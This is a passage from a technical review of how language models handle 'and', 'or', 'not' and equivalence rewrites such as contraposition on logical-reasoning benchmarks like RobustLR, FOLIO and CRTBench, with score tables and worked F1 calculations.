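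| OR+NOT | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| All | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

RoBERTa scores 0.17 higher on the AND edits when its training data includes "and", and 0.16 higher on the OR edits when it includes "or". Sanyal and colleagues infer that a model needs training data closely aligned with the operators in the test. But T5-3B does equally well on the AND edits whether or not its training rules include "and".

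RoBERTa does worse on both the AND edits and the NOT edits when trained on the All set than on the AND+NOT set, even though the All set covers every form of rule in the tests. This may be partly because the number of examples is fixed at 50,000, so a set with more operators has fewer examples of each.

Training on OR can even lower a model's score on the AND edits. T5-3B scores 0.44 on them after training on OR+NOT, against 0.58 after training on NOT alone. In the earlier draft, RoBERTa fell from 0.62 to 0.39 in the same comparison. A model trained on OR+NOT sees many two-condition rules that apply whenever either condition is met. If it learned to read every two-condition rule this way, it would apply a rule that requires "kind and round" to someone who is only kind. This explanation fits the scores, but nobody has tested it.

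Some of the difficulty comes from sentences that have nothing to do with the proof. Sanyal and colleagues call these distractors, and made a second version of the contrast sets without them. The models generally did better on it, or about the same. The draft gives exact figures for RoBERTa, whose score rose from 0.74 to 0.83 on AND and from 0.55 to 0.60 on OR when distractors were removed. Most of the errors on OR therefore remain even without distractors.

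RoBERTa's average on the edited theories rose as it was trained on more of the All set and then levelled off, so more training data of the same kind does not solve the problem.

### Newer models on RobustLR

In *LogicTree*, He and Roy (2025) gave 240 RobustLR problems to three models later than GPT-3 and asked them to reason step by step before answering. They checked the reasoning by hand and counted an answer as correct only if every step leading to it was valid. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 62.1% of the problems, GPT-4o on 79.6% and Llama-3.3 70B on 80.0%.

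A program then organized the search for a proof. It kept a list of known facts and prompted the model for one small step at a time, such as identifying which rules a fact was relevant to, or what followed from one rule and the facts it needed. If the search ended without an answer, the program returned Unknown. With this help, GPT-4o reached 97.9%, Llama 97.5% and GPT-4o-mini 87.1%.

The two larger models could evidently apply RobustLR's rules one at a time, whatever operators they contained, and made most of their mistakes when combining the steps. The comparison is less informative about AND, OR and NOT separately, because the 240 problems mix contrast edits with equivalence rewrites. The percentages are also not comparable with the F1 scores from 2022, which ignore the reasoning and average over groups of edited theories.

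### Operator edits on existing problems

RobustLR's theories are synthetic, and its edits follow three fixed tables. Thatikonda and colleagues instead edited existing benchmark problems from FOLIO, Logical Deduction and AR-LSAT. Logical Deduction has puzzles about the order of objects, such as books on a shelf, and AR-LSAT has harder puzzles from the law school admission test.

On FOLIO, an edit changes "or" to "and", swaps "or" with "either one or the other but not both", or deletes a "not". It never changes "and" to "or", because FOLIO often uses "and" just to describe what something is. For example, the formula for *The Legend of Zelda* describes something that is a game and is *The Legend of Zelda*, which would make little sense with "or". On Logical Deduction, an edit either reverses a comparison, so that "to the right of" becomes "to the left of", or swaps "equal" with "not equal".

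In the first experiment, the editing program works through a problem sentence by sentence and keeps each edit that leaves the correct answer unchanged. The edits accumulate, so the problem moves steadily further from its original form. Accuracy changes little. After four edits on Logical Deduction, Gemma3-27B goes from 84.3% to 84.7% and the smaller Qwen3-4B from 96.0% to 95.7%. On FOLIO, Qwen3-4B falls from 88.0% to 84.6% after two edits.

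Part of this stability comes from how accuracy is calculated. When a problem has no valid second edit, the calculation reuses the model's answer to the unedited problem. Only 26 of the 117 FOLIO problems had a second edit, so the answers to the other 91 could not change.

The flip rate, which counts only edited problems, shows a much larger change. On the 26 FOLIO problems with two edits, Gemma3-27B's answers flipped on seven, or 27%, and Qwen3-4B's on six. The rate depends heavily on the type of problem. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, flipped on 19% of the same FOLIO problems and 23% of the AR-LSAT problems with three edits, but on less than 1% of the Logical Deduction problems at every number of edits reported. Its FOLIO rate was not significantly above 5%, the level the study treated as practically meaningful.

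Some of the flips probably have nothing to do with the edits. Gemma3-1B, the smallest model, flipped on 41% of FOLIO problems after one edit. When it made 32 attempts at each problem instead of one, the rate fell to 3%. An edit that changed how the model processed the problem should have had an effect in both cases. The steadier answers were no more accurate, however, and the model was right on 41% of FOLIO problems both before and after the edit.

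### When the answer should change

In their second experiment, Thatikonda and colleagues made one edit at a time and compared edits that keep the correct answer with edits that change it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the same problems before editing, and how often a model gave the original answer after an edit that changed the correct one.

| Model | FOLIO, same answer | FOLIO, new answer | Original answer kept | Deduction, new answer | Original answer kept |
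|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | −5.6 | −27.3 | 36% | +2.9 | 24% |
| Gemma3-4B | +2.4 | −29.3 | 30% | −0.3 | 13% |
| Gemma3-12B | +5.9 | −16.0 | 29% | −7.7 | 17% |
| Gemma3-27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | 28% | −13.0 | 13% |
| Llama3-8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | 42% | −8.7 | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | 16% | −0.3 | 3% |
| Phi-4-mini | −0.5 | −4.7 | 23% | −8.2 | 19% |

On FOLIO, label-preserving edits reduce accuracy only slightly, while label-changing edits lower it by 16 to 29 points for most models. Even Qwen3-4B, which got 94% of the original problems right, got only 71% right after the label-changing edits. Thatikonda and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on patterns they associate with the original questions and answers. The benchmarks are public, so they could have been in a model's training data.

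The FOLIO column of kept answers is weaker evidence for this than it seems. FOLIO has three possible answers, so each edited problem has two wrong answers, one of which is the original, and random mistakes would match the original half the time. Gemma3-4B was wrong on 57% of the edited problems and gave the original answer on 30%, which is close to half of its mistakes. Gemma3-12B was wrong on 42% and gave the original answer on 29%, which is more clearly above half. Logical Deduction puzzles usually have more than two wrong options, and Gemma3-27B still gave the original answer in about half of its mistakes there, which suggests that it is somewhat biased toward the original answer.

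These results do not show why models tend to keep the original answer. A model that had never seen the original problem would also give that answer if it overlooked a single changed word, which is the behavior Dhanda's inertia score measures. Thatikonda and colleagues also note that changing a problem's answer often requires substantially different reasoning, so some of the lost accuracy may come from harder problems. The sample is also small, with 69 label-changing edits to 50 FOLIO problems. All seven models in the table are open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and larger models might adapt better.

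### "Not" in the question

The edits so far change the facts and rules. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead negates the question and leaves the background text unchanged. One pair is "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?". A model that answers the first with "New Delhi" should answer the second with anything else, ideally another city.

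A program built the pairs by negating questions from six benchmarks, which cover fact questions, reasoning problems and questions about images. It used "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". A language model then screened out pairs in which the negation was ungrammatical, ambiguous or did not apply to the whole question, leaving 105,048 of the 126,756 pairs. The researchers tested eight models on about half of these and looked only at pairs whose original question the model had answered correctly.

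The table shows how often the models repeated their original answer. The reasoning benchmarks, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds, use questions about invented people, so a model has to combine facts from the accompanying text, much as it would with a rule base.

| Model | All benchmarks | PhantomWiki | SynthWorlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 61% | 34% | 65% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 53% | 50% | 58% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 37% | 30% | 57% |
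| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 37% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71% | 73% | 68% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 54% | 35% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 61% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 33% | 65% |

When the models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city in place of the original one. They repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. This is odd if negation is understood as exclusion, because a model that can reliably identify the capital of India should be better able to avoid naming it.

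To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined Gemma 3-12B's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the network draws on. One head normally attends to the words that identify the answer, such as "India". "Not" reduced the share of this head's attention on those words from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed to. Doubling the effect of "not" on a selected group of neurons made the model change its answer in about 41% of the failed cases. So "not" does affect the network, but often too weakly to overcome a strongly supported answer.

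They used this finding to design a training method that requires a larger shift when the model is more confident in its original answer. After training on one benchmark of fact questions, Gemma 3-12B changed its answer in 97% of cases on that benchmark, up from 58%, and in 85% on the other five, up from 47%. Its average on four general benchmarks barely changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct alternatives produced similar rates, but the model then relied on a few stock answers.

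The failure rates may partly reflect how unnatural the questions are, since the screening explicitly ignored whether a question sounded natural. People rarely ask what is not the capital of India, so a model may treat the "not" as a typing error and answer as if it weren't there. In a rule such as "If Erin is not kind then she is smart", the "not" is an ordinary part of the sentence, so a model should be less likely to ignore it.

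The same concern applies to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which kept the logic of each problem fixed and varied the wording of the question about whether the conclusion follows. Across 29 models, average accuracy was between 67.6% and 71.4% for the five affirmative forms of the question, and between 29.2% and 58.4% for the negated forms. The form "does it not follow" lowered accuracy the most, with drops of 60 points or more for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma4-31B. But in everyday English, someone who asks "Does it not follow that Erin is smart?" usually expects a "yes" if it does follow, and the benchmark counts that answer as an error.

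Strong models can do well when negation is part of the argument itself. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from generalizations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Models with an overall score above 90% mostly handled the inferences involving negation well. The exceptions included the GPT-4o models, which scored at or below chance on three of the inference patterns when the prompt contained no solved examples. Weaker models varied widely across patterns, which the paper attributes to quirks of particular models rather than a general failure with negation.

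## Why most failures are missed Unknown answers

Sanyal and colleagues also report the contrast scores separately for versions labeled True, False and Unknown. Models trained on the All set do well on the True and False versions and badly on the Unknown ones, whichever operator the edit adds.

### Scores by correct label

| Edits | Model | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | RoBERTa-large | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
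| AND | T5-Large | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| AND | T5-3B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| OR | RoBERTa-large | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| OR | T5-Large | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| OR | T5-3B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| NOT | RoBERTa-large | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| NOT | T5-Large | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| NOT | T5-3B | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The paper does not name the metric in this breakdown. It cannot be ordinary F1, because a model that labels most Unknown versions True or False would have many false positives and an F1 well below 0.9 for those two labels. The figures could be the share of versions with a given label that the model got right, or an F1 computed on those versions alone, which is never lower than that share. Either way, RoBERTa got at most 28% of the Unknown versions in the AND set right.

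An AND group has three versions labeled True or False and four labeled Unknown. An OR group has five labeled True or False and two labeled Unknown, and a NOT group has two of each. Weighted by these counts, missed Unknown answers make up more than two thirds of each model's errors on every set, and more than 85% on the AND edits.

The models can answer Unknown. RoBERTa scored 1.00 on held-out problems, which include all three labels, but it misses Unknown answers that an edit creates.

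People handle these versions much better. In the paper's earlier draft, graduate students scored 0.89 on a sample of AND edits and 0.84 on a sample of OR edits, both without distractors. Someone who never answered Unknown could not score above 0.43 on the AND edits, so the students must have recognized most of the Unknown versions. In the final study, the question explicitly offered students the option that "we cannot say anything about it", which may have helped.

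Sanyal and colleagues conclude that models with more parameters are better at learning the Unknown label. The T5 results support this: T5-3B scores two to four times as high as T5-Large on Unknown versions, though it still misses more than half of them on every set.

### Keeping the old answer is not enough to explain the errors

A model that ignored every edit and repeated its answer to the base theory would also miss the Unknown versions. The NOT edits can distinguish this behavior from a specific problem with Unknown. Each NOT group contains exactly one True version and one False version. One is the base theory, and the other is the version with a negated head, such as "If Erin is kind then she is not smart", so the average of the True and False scores is the average for these two versions.

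T5-Large averages 0.91 across the two labels and scores 1.00 on the base theories, so it must get about 82% of the negated heads right. The same calculation gives about 95% for T5-3B and 52% for RoBERTa, whereas a model that kept its old answer would get 0%.

The T5 models usually switch between True and False when an edit negates the head, but they seldom switch to Unknown when an edit negates the body. Ignoring edits may still account for a large share of RoBERTa's errors, since it answers only about half of the questions with a negated head correctly.

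### Hard operators or frequent Unknowns

The ranking of operators by difficulty now looks less secure, since an operator could appear hard simply because its edits often make the answer Unknown. The correct answer is Unknown for none of the versions that only add OR, half of those that only add AND, half of those that add OR with negation, two thirds of those that only add negation, and three quarters of those that add AND with negation. T5-Large's scores decrease in exactly this order. RoBERTa's do too, except that its score is lower for negation alone than for AND with negation.

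Results from the earlier draft show how much the AND score depends on the Unknown label. Sanyal and colleagues trained one copy of RoBERTa on theories with no AND, OR or NOT. It never answered False correctly, because its training data had no False statements. Yet it scored 0.60 on the AND edits, while a copy trained on OR and negation scored 0.39. The copy trained without operators had learned to answer Unknown often, and scored 0.96 on the Unknown versions.

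The final study's control run leaves Unknown out of training and testing. In that run, RoBERTa scores 0.83 on the AND edits, 0.77 on the OR edits and 0.90 on the NOT edits. The NOT edits, which are the hardest when Unknown is included, become the easiest.

These scores are not directly comparable with those that include Unknown, because the control has fewer versions per group and only two possible answers. A program that always repeated the correct answer to the base theory would score 0.53, 0.45 and 0.33 in the control. RoBERTa does far better. If it makes no mistakes on the base theories, its 0.90 on the NOT edits means that it gets roughly 85% of the negated heads right.

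Removing the Unknown versions also removes every version in which an edit negates the body or a new fact contradicts a condition. The remaining edits add negation only in the head, so the control shows that a negated conclusion is fairly easy for RoBERTa but cannot show whether a negated condition is.

Conditions in the base theories can contain "not" too. For example, a theory might state "Erin is not young" and add the rule "Anne is round if Erin is not young". RoBERTa scores 1.00 on the base theories, so the word "not" in a condition does not by itself cause mistakes. The mistakes occur when the fact and the condition make the same claim with opposite signs, as with "Erin is kind" and "If Erin is not kind". RobustLR's edits always produce Unknown in that situation, so its scores cannot show whether the model has difficulty with the opposite signs or with answering Unknown.

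### A program that only matches words

The pattern of mistakes resembles that of a very crude procedure that applies a rule whenever the known facts mention any of the rule's conditions. The procedure ignores whether a condition is negated and whether "and" or "or" joins it to another, but it reads the rule's conclusion correctly. Given "Erin is kind" and "If Erin is kind and round then she is not smart", it answers that "Erin is smart" is False, when the correct answer is Unknown. It applies rules the same way at every step of a longer proof.

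Sanyal and colleagues did not test such a program, but its scores follow from their lists of edits. Take an AND group whose base statement is True. The program answers True for the four versions whose head is "smart" and False for the three whose head is "not smart". Two of the True answers and one of the False answers are correct, so

F1 for True = (2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 2 + 0) = 0.67,

F1 for False = (2 × 1) / (2 × 1 + 2 + 0) = 0.50,

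and F1 for Unknown is 0. The group has two True versions, one False version and four Unknown ones, so the weighted F1 is (2 × 0.67 + 1 × 0.50 + 4 × 0) / 7 = 0.26. If the base statement is False, True and False swap and the score stays the same. The next table gives the program's score on each set, next to those of the models trained on All.

| Edits | Word-matching program | RoBERTa-large | T5-Large | T5-3B |
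|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| OR | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| NOT | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

RoBERTa and T5-Large score about the same as the program on the OR edits and slightly higher on the NOT edits. Both do better on the AND edits. T5-3B is well ahead on AND and NOT, so it must at least sometimes be using information that the program ignores.

A model can score about the same as the program without working like it. On the OR edits, RoBERTa's score is close to the program's partly by coincidence, because two differences nearly cancel. The program scores 1.00 on the versions that only add OR, while RoBERTa scores 0.81. On the versions that add OR with negation, the program scores 0.40 and RoBERTa 0.50.

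Different procedures can also give identical answers. A program that finds the rule about being smart and copies the sign of its head, without using the facts, would answer every version of the small theory in the same way. That program would fail on ordinary held-out problems, where many rules have conditions that no fact supports, but word matching might succeed on them, depending on how the training theories were made.

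### What the training theories leave undecided

The printed sampling algorithm suggests that a model can fit the training data without learning the difference between AND and OR. When a rule has two conditions, the algorithm draws both from literals with the same truth value, so the theory should prove both or neither. It then joins them with either "and" or "or".

Both conditions of a rule therefore hold, or neither does. The table shows what this means for a rule that makes Erin smart.

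| Known about Erin | "If kind and round" | "If kind or round" | Produced by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| kind, round | Applies | Applies | Yes |
| neither | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes |
| kind only | Does not apply | Applies | No |

The two connectives give different results only in the last row, which the algorithm never produces. A model could treat every "and" as "or", treat every "or" as "and", or check only one of the two conditions, and still get all the training problems right.

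All four Unknown versions in an AND group fall in the last row. In each, Erin is kind, and the theory either leaves open whether she is round or states that she is not. These versions differ from the Unknown training statements, where the chain of rules leads back to claims that are missing from the facts altogether. A model that has learned to answer Unknown only when nothing supports a rule will miss an Unknown answer that depends on a single unmet condition.

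The algorithm also appears to give each literal only one sign per theory, because it sets the sign before it builds any rules. If so, no training theory would combine the fact "Erin is kind" with a rule that begins "If Erin is not kind", and a model could ignore "not" in rule bodies without losing training accuracy. The word-matching program would then get every training problem right.

The released data contradicts this second point. One theory has the rules "If Charlie is nice then The brother of Bob is Charlie" and "Gary is not blue if Charlie is not the brother of Bob". A model that ignored "not" would wrongly connect these two rules. If many training problems depended on such pairs, ignoring "not" would lower the held-out score. It is unclear how many do. The printed algorithm is not a complete guide because it contains at least one error. If followed literally, it would label every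 provable statement False.

The point about AND and OR may also explain why scores in the control run were, oddly, lower on OR (0.77) than on AND (0.83), although nobody has tested this explanation. Without Unknown, the theory proves or disproves every statement, so in theories built this way both conditions hold in every two-condition rule of the proof. The AND edits that remain in the control follow this pattern. Half of the remaining OR edits break it, because Erin is kind but the theory does not say whether she is round.

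### How far shortcuts explain the errors

Sanyal and colleagues could balance True and False exactly, but Unknown only roughly, so simple counts might still correlate with the Unknown label in the training data. In the control run, which has no Unknown label, RoBERTa still falls about 15% short of a perfect score. They conclude that shortcuts based on counting rules or negations cannot fully explain the failures.

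This is a good argument about counting, but it does not cover shortcuts that come from the structure of the rules, because balancing the labels does not separate conditions that always hold or fail together. The remaining gap shows that word matching is not the whole cause either, because every rule in the control's proofs should apply, and the word-matching program would therefore score 1.00 on all three sets. RoBERTa must also sometimes fail to apply a rule that it should, or misread the head.

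Other evidence comes from changing the training set. The next table gives RoBERTa's scores on the AND edits by label.

| Training set | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| AND+NOT | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| OR+NOT | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| All | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.28 |

After training on AND+NOT, RoBERTa scores 0.48 on the Unknown versions, and its scores on True and False are about the same as after training on All. A model that applied a rule whenever one of its conditions was satisfied would score 0 on Unknown. According to the printed algorithm, nothing in the AND+NOT set shows that "and" requires both conditions, so RoBERTa may have learned some of this in pretraining. T5-3B scores 0.53 on the Unknown versions after training on NOT alone, where no rule contains "and".

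Training on "or" seems to weaken this knowledge. T5-3B's score on the Unknown versions of the AND edits drops from 0.53 after training on NOT to 0.30 after training on OR+NOT, while its scores on the True and False versions rise slightly. This fits the suggestion that training on OR+NOT teaches a model to read every two-condition rule as an "or" rule.

The reverse seems to happen when RoBERTa is tested on "or" after training on "and" but not "or". On the OR edits, the copy trained on AND+NOT scores 0.71 on True versions and 0.38 on Unknown versions, while the copy trained on All scores 0.93 and 0.14. Treating "or" as "and" would explain the lost True answers, since a rule that needs only one condition would appear to need two. But the AND+NOT copy also scores higher on the Unknown versions of the NOT edits, at 0.49 against 0.23. Those rules have a single condition, so treating "or" as "and"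 cannot explain the higher score. Part of the improvement on Unknown versions may come from the copy answering Unknown more often.

The earlier draft provides the clearest evidence that the training data does not make these mistakes inevitable. It uses the same AND edits and gives the same steps for building rules, so "and" and "or" should have been just as interchangeable in training. Yet RoBERTa, trained on all three operators, scored 0.83 on the Unknown versions of the AND edits and only 0.75 on the True and False ones. It still scored only 0.39 on the Unknown versions of the OR edits. Some difference between the two training sets or the training runs must have changed how RoBERTa handled "and", but it is unclear which.

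## Contraposition and other rewrites that keep the meaning

RobustLR also has three test sets in which a program replaces rules with equivalent ones, so the correct answer never changes. RoBERTa solves almost every unedited problem but gets most theories wrong once the program has contraposed their rules.

### The laws behind the rewrites

Two sentences are equivalent if they are false in exactly the same cases. A pair of rules counts as false when at least one of the rules is false. In the table, → stands for "if ... then", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ≡ for "is equivalent to".

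| Law | Original | Rewrite | Both are false only when Erin is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraposition: p → q ≡ ¬q → ¬p | If Erin is quiet then she is smart. | If Erin is not smart then she is not quiet. | quiet and not smart |
| Merged heads: (p → q) ∧ (p → r) ≡ p → (q ∧ r) | If Erin is quiet then she is smart. If Erin is quiet then she is kind. | If Erin is quiet then she is smart and kind. | quiet but not both smart and kind |
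| Merged bodies: (p → q) ∧ (r → q) ≡ (p ∨ r) → q | If Erin is quiet then she is smart. If Erin is round then she is smart. | If Erin is quiet or round then she is smart. | quiet or round, but not smart |
| De Morgan for "and": ¬(p ∧ q) ≡ ¬p ∨ ¬q | Erin is not both kind and round. | Erin is not kind or she is not round. | kind and round |
| De Morgan for "or": ¬(p ∨ q) ≡ ¬p ∧ ¬q | Erin is neither kind nor round. | Erin is not kind and she is not round. | kind, round or both |
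| Double negation: p ≡ ¬¬p | Erin is kind. | It is not the case that Erin is not kind. | not kind |
| Material implication: p → q ≡ ¬p ∨ q | If Erin is quiet then she is smart. | Erin is not quiet or she is smart. | quiet and not smart |

Contraposition keeps a rule's meaning because the original and the rewrite are false in the same case. A rule is false only when its body is true and its head is false. "If Erin is quiet, then Erin is smart" is therefore false only when Erin is quiet and not smart, and so is "If Erin is not smart, then Erin is not quiet". Swapping the body and head without negating them would give a different rule, which the original does not imply.

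Rewriting a rule with two conditions takes both contraposition and De Morgan's law. Contraposition turns "If Erin is kind and cold then she is quiet" into "If Erin is not quiet then she is not both kind and cold", and De Morgan's law turns the new head into "not kind or not cold". RobustLR's training rules never have "or" in the head, so the fine-tuned models were not trained on rules of this form.

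### Why contraposition is hard for forward inference

Here is a small theory in which "Erin is smart" is True:

- Erin is kind.
- If Erin is kind then she is quiet.
- If Erin is quiet then she is smart.

Contraposing both rules gives:

- Erin is kind.
- If Erin is not quiet then she is not kind.
- If Erin is not smart then she is not quiet.

Forward inference derives "Erin is smart" from the original theory in two steps. In the rewritten theory, the only fact matches neither rule's body, so inference stops immediately and the statement looks Unknown.

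We can still prove by contradiction that Erin is smart. If she were not smart, the last rule would make her not quiet, and the other rule would then make her not kind, which contradicts the fact that she is kind. This proof uses as many rules as the original one, but it has to start by assuming that the statement is false. A model trained on problems that forward inference can solve doesn't have to learn to do this.

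Material implication causes a similar problem. "Erin is not quiet or she is smart" has no body for a fact to match, and the reader has to rule out one option to infer the other. The two merges keep every rule going from conditions to conclusion, so forward inference derives the same facts before and after.

A merge can make a problem easier. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) gives a theory with the fact "Anne is green or blue", a rule that green people are cold and a rule that blue people are cold. Neither rule matches the fact, because Anne could be either color, so a proof has to go through both cases. The merged rule, "If someone is green or blue then they are cold", matches the fact directly.

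### Validity depends on the meaning of "not"

Contraposition is valid in classical logic but not under negation as failure, where "not" means "there is no proof". *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases* (Brass, 2017) shows this with a library example. One rule says that a book is available if the library owns it and it is not borrowed. In classical logic, this is equivalent to a rule that a book is borrowed if the library owns it and it is not available. But if the second rule replaces the first in Prolog, a programming language that uses negation as failure, nothing in the program proves that any book is available, so Prolog derives that every book the library owns is borrowed.

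The University of Halle's *Negation*, a later version of these lecture notes, suggests reading "not p" as a separate claim, not_p, which need not be the opposite of p. Under that reading, swapping a rule's head with a negated condition is not contraposition. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added classical negation to logic programs alongside negation as failure, because traditional programs could not deal directly with incomplete information.

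The theory about Erin changes in the same way. Under the closed-world assumption, "Erin is smart" is True before the rewrite, but afterwards there is no proof of it. A solver that allows "not" in the head of a rule then uses the last rule to conclude that she is not quiet and the other rule to conclude that she is not kind, which contradicts a fact, while a solver that does not allow it cannot use the rules at all. A model trained on closed-world labels would therefore be right, by its own convention, to change its answer. RobustLR's labels for contraposed theories are correct only in classical logic, whereas its merges keep the label under either convention.

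Bao and colleagues measured how often the two conventions disagree. They translated 187 closed-world questions into Lean, a proof-checking language that uses classical logic. Lean confirmed 104 of the 105 answers labeled True but only 30 of the 82 labeled False. Lean confirmed none of the 20 False answers to questions where they had removed an essential rule, because removing a rule can leave a claim unproved but does not refute it.

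### RobustLR's equivalence sets

For the contraposition set, Sanyal and colleagues rewrite every rule in the theory. For each merge set, they combine a pair of rules. The score is again weighted F1, computed over each base theory and its one rewritten version. The table gives the results after training on All, along with those for GPT-3 and the graduate students.

| | Contraposition | Merged heads | Merged bodies |
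|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| T5-Large | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| T5-3B | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| T5-11B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Graduate students | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Contraposition is the hardest of the three rewrites for nearly every model, and for people too. Sanyal and colleagues attribute this to the two negations it adds. RoBERTa scores between 0.78 and 0.80 whichever of the four training sets it is trained on, so the choice makes almost no difference. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn both what the operators mean and how they interact with "if ... then".

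They attribute the higher scores on merges to the compound rules in the training data. This explanation fits the results on merged bodies, where RoBERTa scores 0.74 after training on NOT, which has no compound rules, and at least 0.94 after training on any other set. It does not fit the results on merged heads, where RoBERTa already scores 0.91 after training on NOT. Larger T5 models do worse than smaller ones on merged heads, although they did better on the contrast edits.

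The paper reports RoBERTa's score on contraposition as 0.79 in the table that compares training sets, but as 0.40 in the table that compares models. The higher figure is more credible because it appears again in the comparison with the run that leaves out Unknown, and it matches the average of the separate scores for True, False and Unknown. The way the score is calculated also rules out 0.40 for a model that gets nearly all the base theories right.

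### What a score of 0.79 means

Each group contains two versions with the same correct label. If a model gets both right, its score for the group is 1. If it gets the base theory right and the rewrite wrong, the label has one true positive, no false positives and one false negative, so

F1 = (2 × 1) / (2 × 1 + 0 + 1) = 0.67.

A model that never misses a base theory therefore cannot score below 0.67, even if it gets every rewrite wrong. If it gets a share w of the rewrites right, its average is

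score = 2/3 + w/3.

A score of 0.79 gives a w of 0.37, so RoBERTa, which scores 1.00 on held-out problems, was right on roughly 37% of the contraposed theories. By the same calculation, it was right on about 79% of the rewrites with merged heads and 82% of those with merged bodies.

The same calculation works for each label.

| | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, score | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
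| RoBERTa-large, rewrites right | 25% | 19% | 70% |
| T5-Large, score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| T5-Large, rewrites right | 16% | 19% | 55% |

Missed Unknown answers caused most of the errors on the contrast edits, but here the Unknown statements are the easy ones, and both models do worse than random guessing on the rest. The merge sets contain no Unknown statements, so a fair comparison between contraposition and merging should leave them out. The gap for RoBERTa then widens from 0.79 against 0.93 to about 0.74 against 0.93.

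A program that had learned forward inference perfectly would have about the same overall score as these models. It would get every base theory right and answer Unknown to almost every contraposed one, scoring 0.67 on True, 0.67 on False and 1.00 on Unknown. That averages 0.78 if the labels are equally common, compared with 0.79 for RoBERTa and 0.77 for T5-Large. The overall score therefore can't distinguish a model that has failed to learn the logic from one that has learned only to run rules forward. The scores by label show that neither model behaves exactly like this program, since both get some of the True and False rewrites right and many of the Unknown ones wrong.

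The result is stranger in the control run without Unknown, where RoBERTa does worse than chance on contraposition. It scores 0.72, which corresponds to answering about 16% of the rewrites correctly. It also scores 1.00 on merged bodies, so it evidently gets the base theories right. With only two possible answers, random guessing would get 50% of the rewrites right and score 0.83. RoBERTa must have given the opposite of the correct answer on about 84% of the contraposed theories.

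A model would do this if it located the rule that mentions "smart" and copied its sign. With "If Erin is quiet then she is smart", the sign is positive and the answer is right. With "If Erin is not smart then she is not quiet", the model would copy the negative sign and wrongly answer that "Erin is smart" is False. Sanyal and colleagues did not test this explanation, but plain confusion about negation would not produce wrong answers so reliably.

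### One law at a time

Bao and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on six logical laws, one at a time, and found almost no errors. BERT and two small generative models, Qwen2 and TinyLlama, all scored 1.000 on contraposition, double negation and De Morgan's laws. The lowest score on any one law was Qwen2's 0.953 on material implication. Combining two to five laws in one problem lowered Qwen2's score to 0.645, while BERT still scored 1.000 and TinyLlama scored 0.993.

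The contraposition result is much weaker evidence than RobustLR's findings, which it seems to contradict. Bao and colleagues built all their problems from one template, so the models could have learned which statements in it are normally true. The same three models scored no higher than 0.295 after an edit that removed an essential rule. A model that makes little use of the rules will fail on that edit but pass every equivalence test.

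### Equivalent questions for general-purpose models

An equivalence rewrite lets a tester find mistakes without knowing the correct answer. If a model answers two equivalent problems differently, at least one answer is wrong. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and *LGMT* (2026) applies it to language models with rewrites based on contraposition, De Morgan's laws and laws about "all" and "some". *LGMT* (2026) also describes a tool of the same name, which comes with 3,091 groups of problems from the logic benchmarks FOLIO, LogicNLI and ProverQA. When users add their own rewrites, the Z3 solver first checks that they are equivalences. The method cannot detect a mistake when a model gives the same wrong answer to both problems.

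Scoring against known answers avoids this blind spot. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces CRTBench, a set of 350 question families, 50 in each of seven categories. Each family has a base question and four rewritten versions. One version reverses the question, so the answer changes from "Yes" to "No", and the other three keep the original answer. In a typical base question, the model is given that the ground is wet if it rains and that it is raining, and must answer whether the ground is wet.

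The table gives percentages. The columns for single rewrites show how often a model got both the base question and that version right.

| Model | Base accuracy | Consistency | Contraposition | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
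| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
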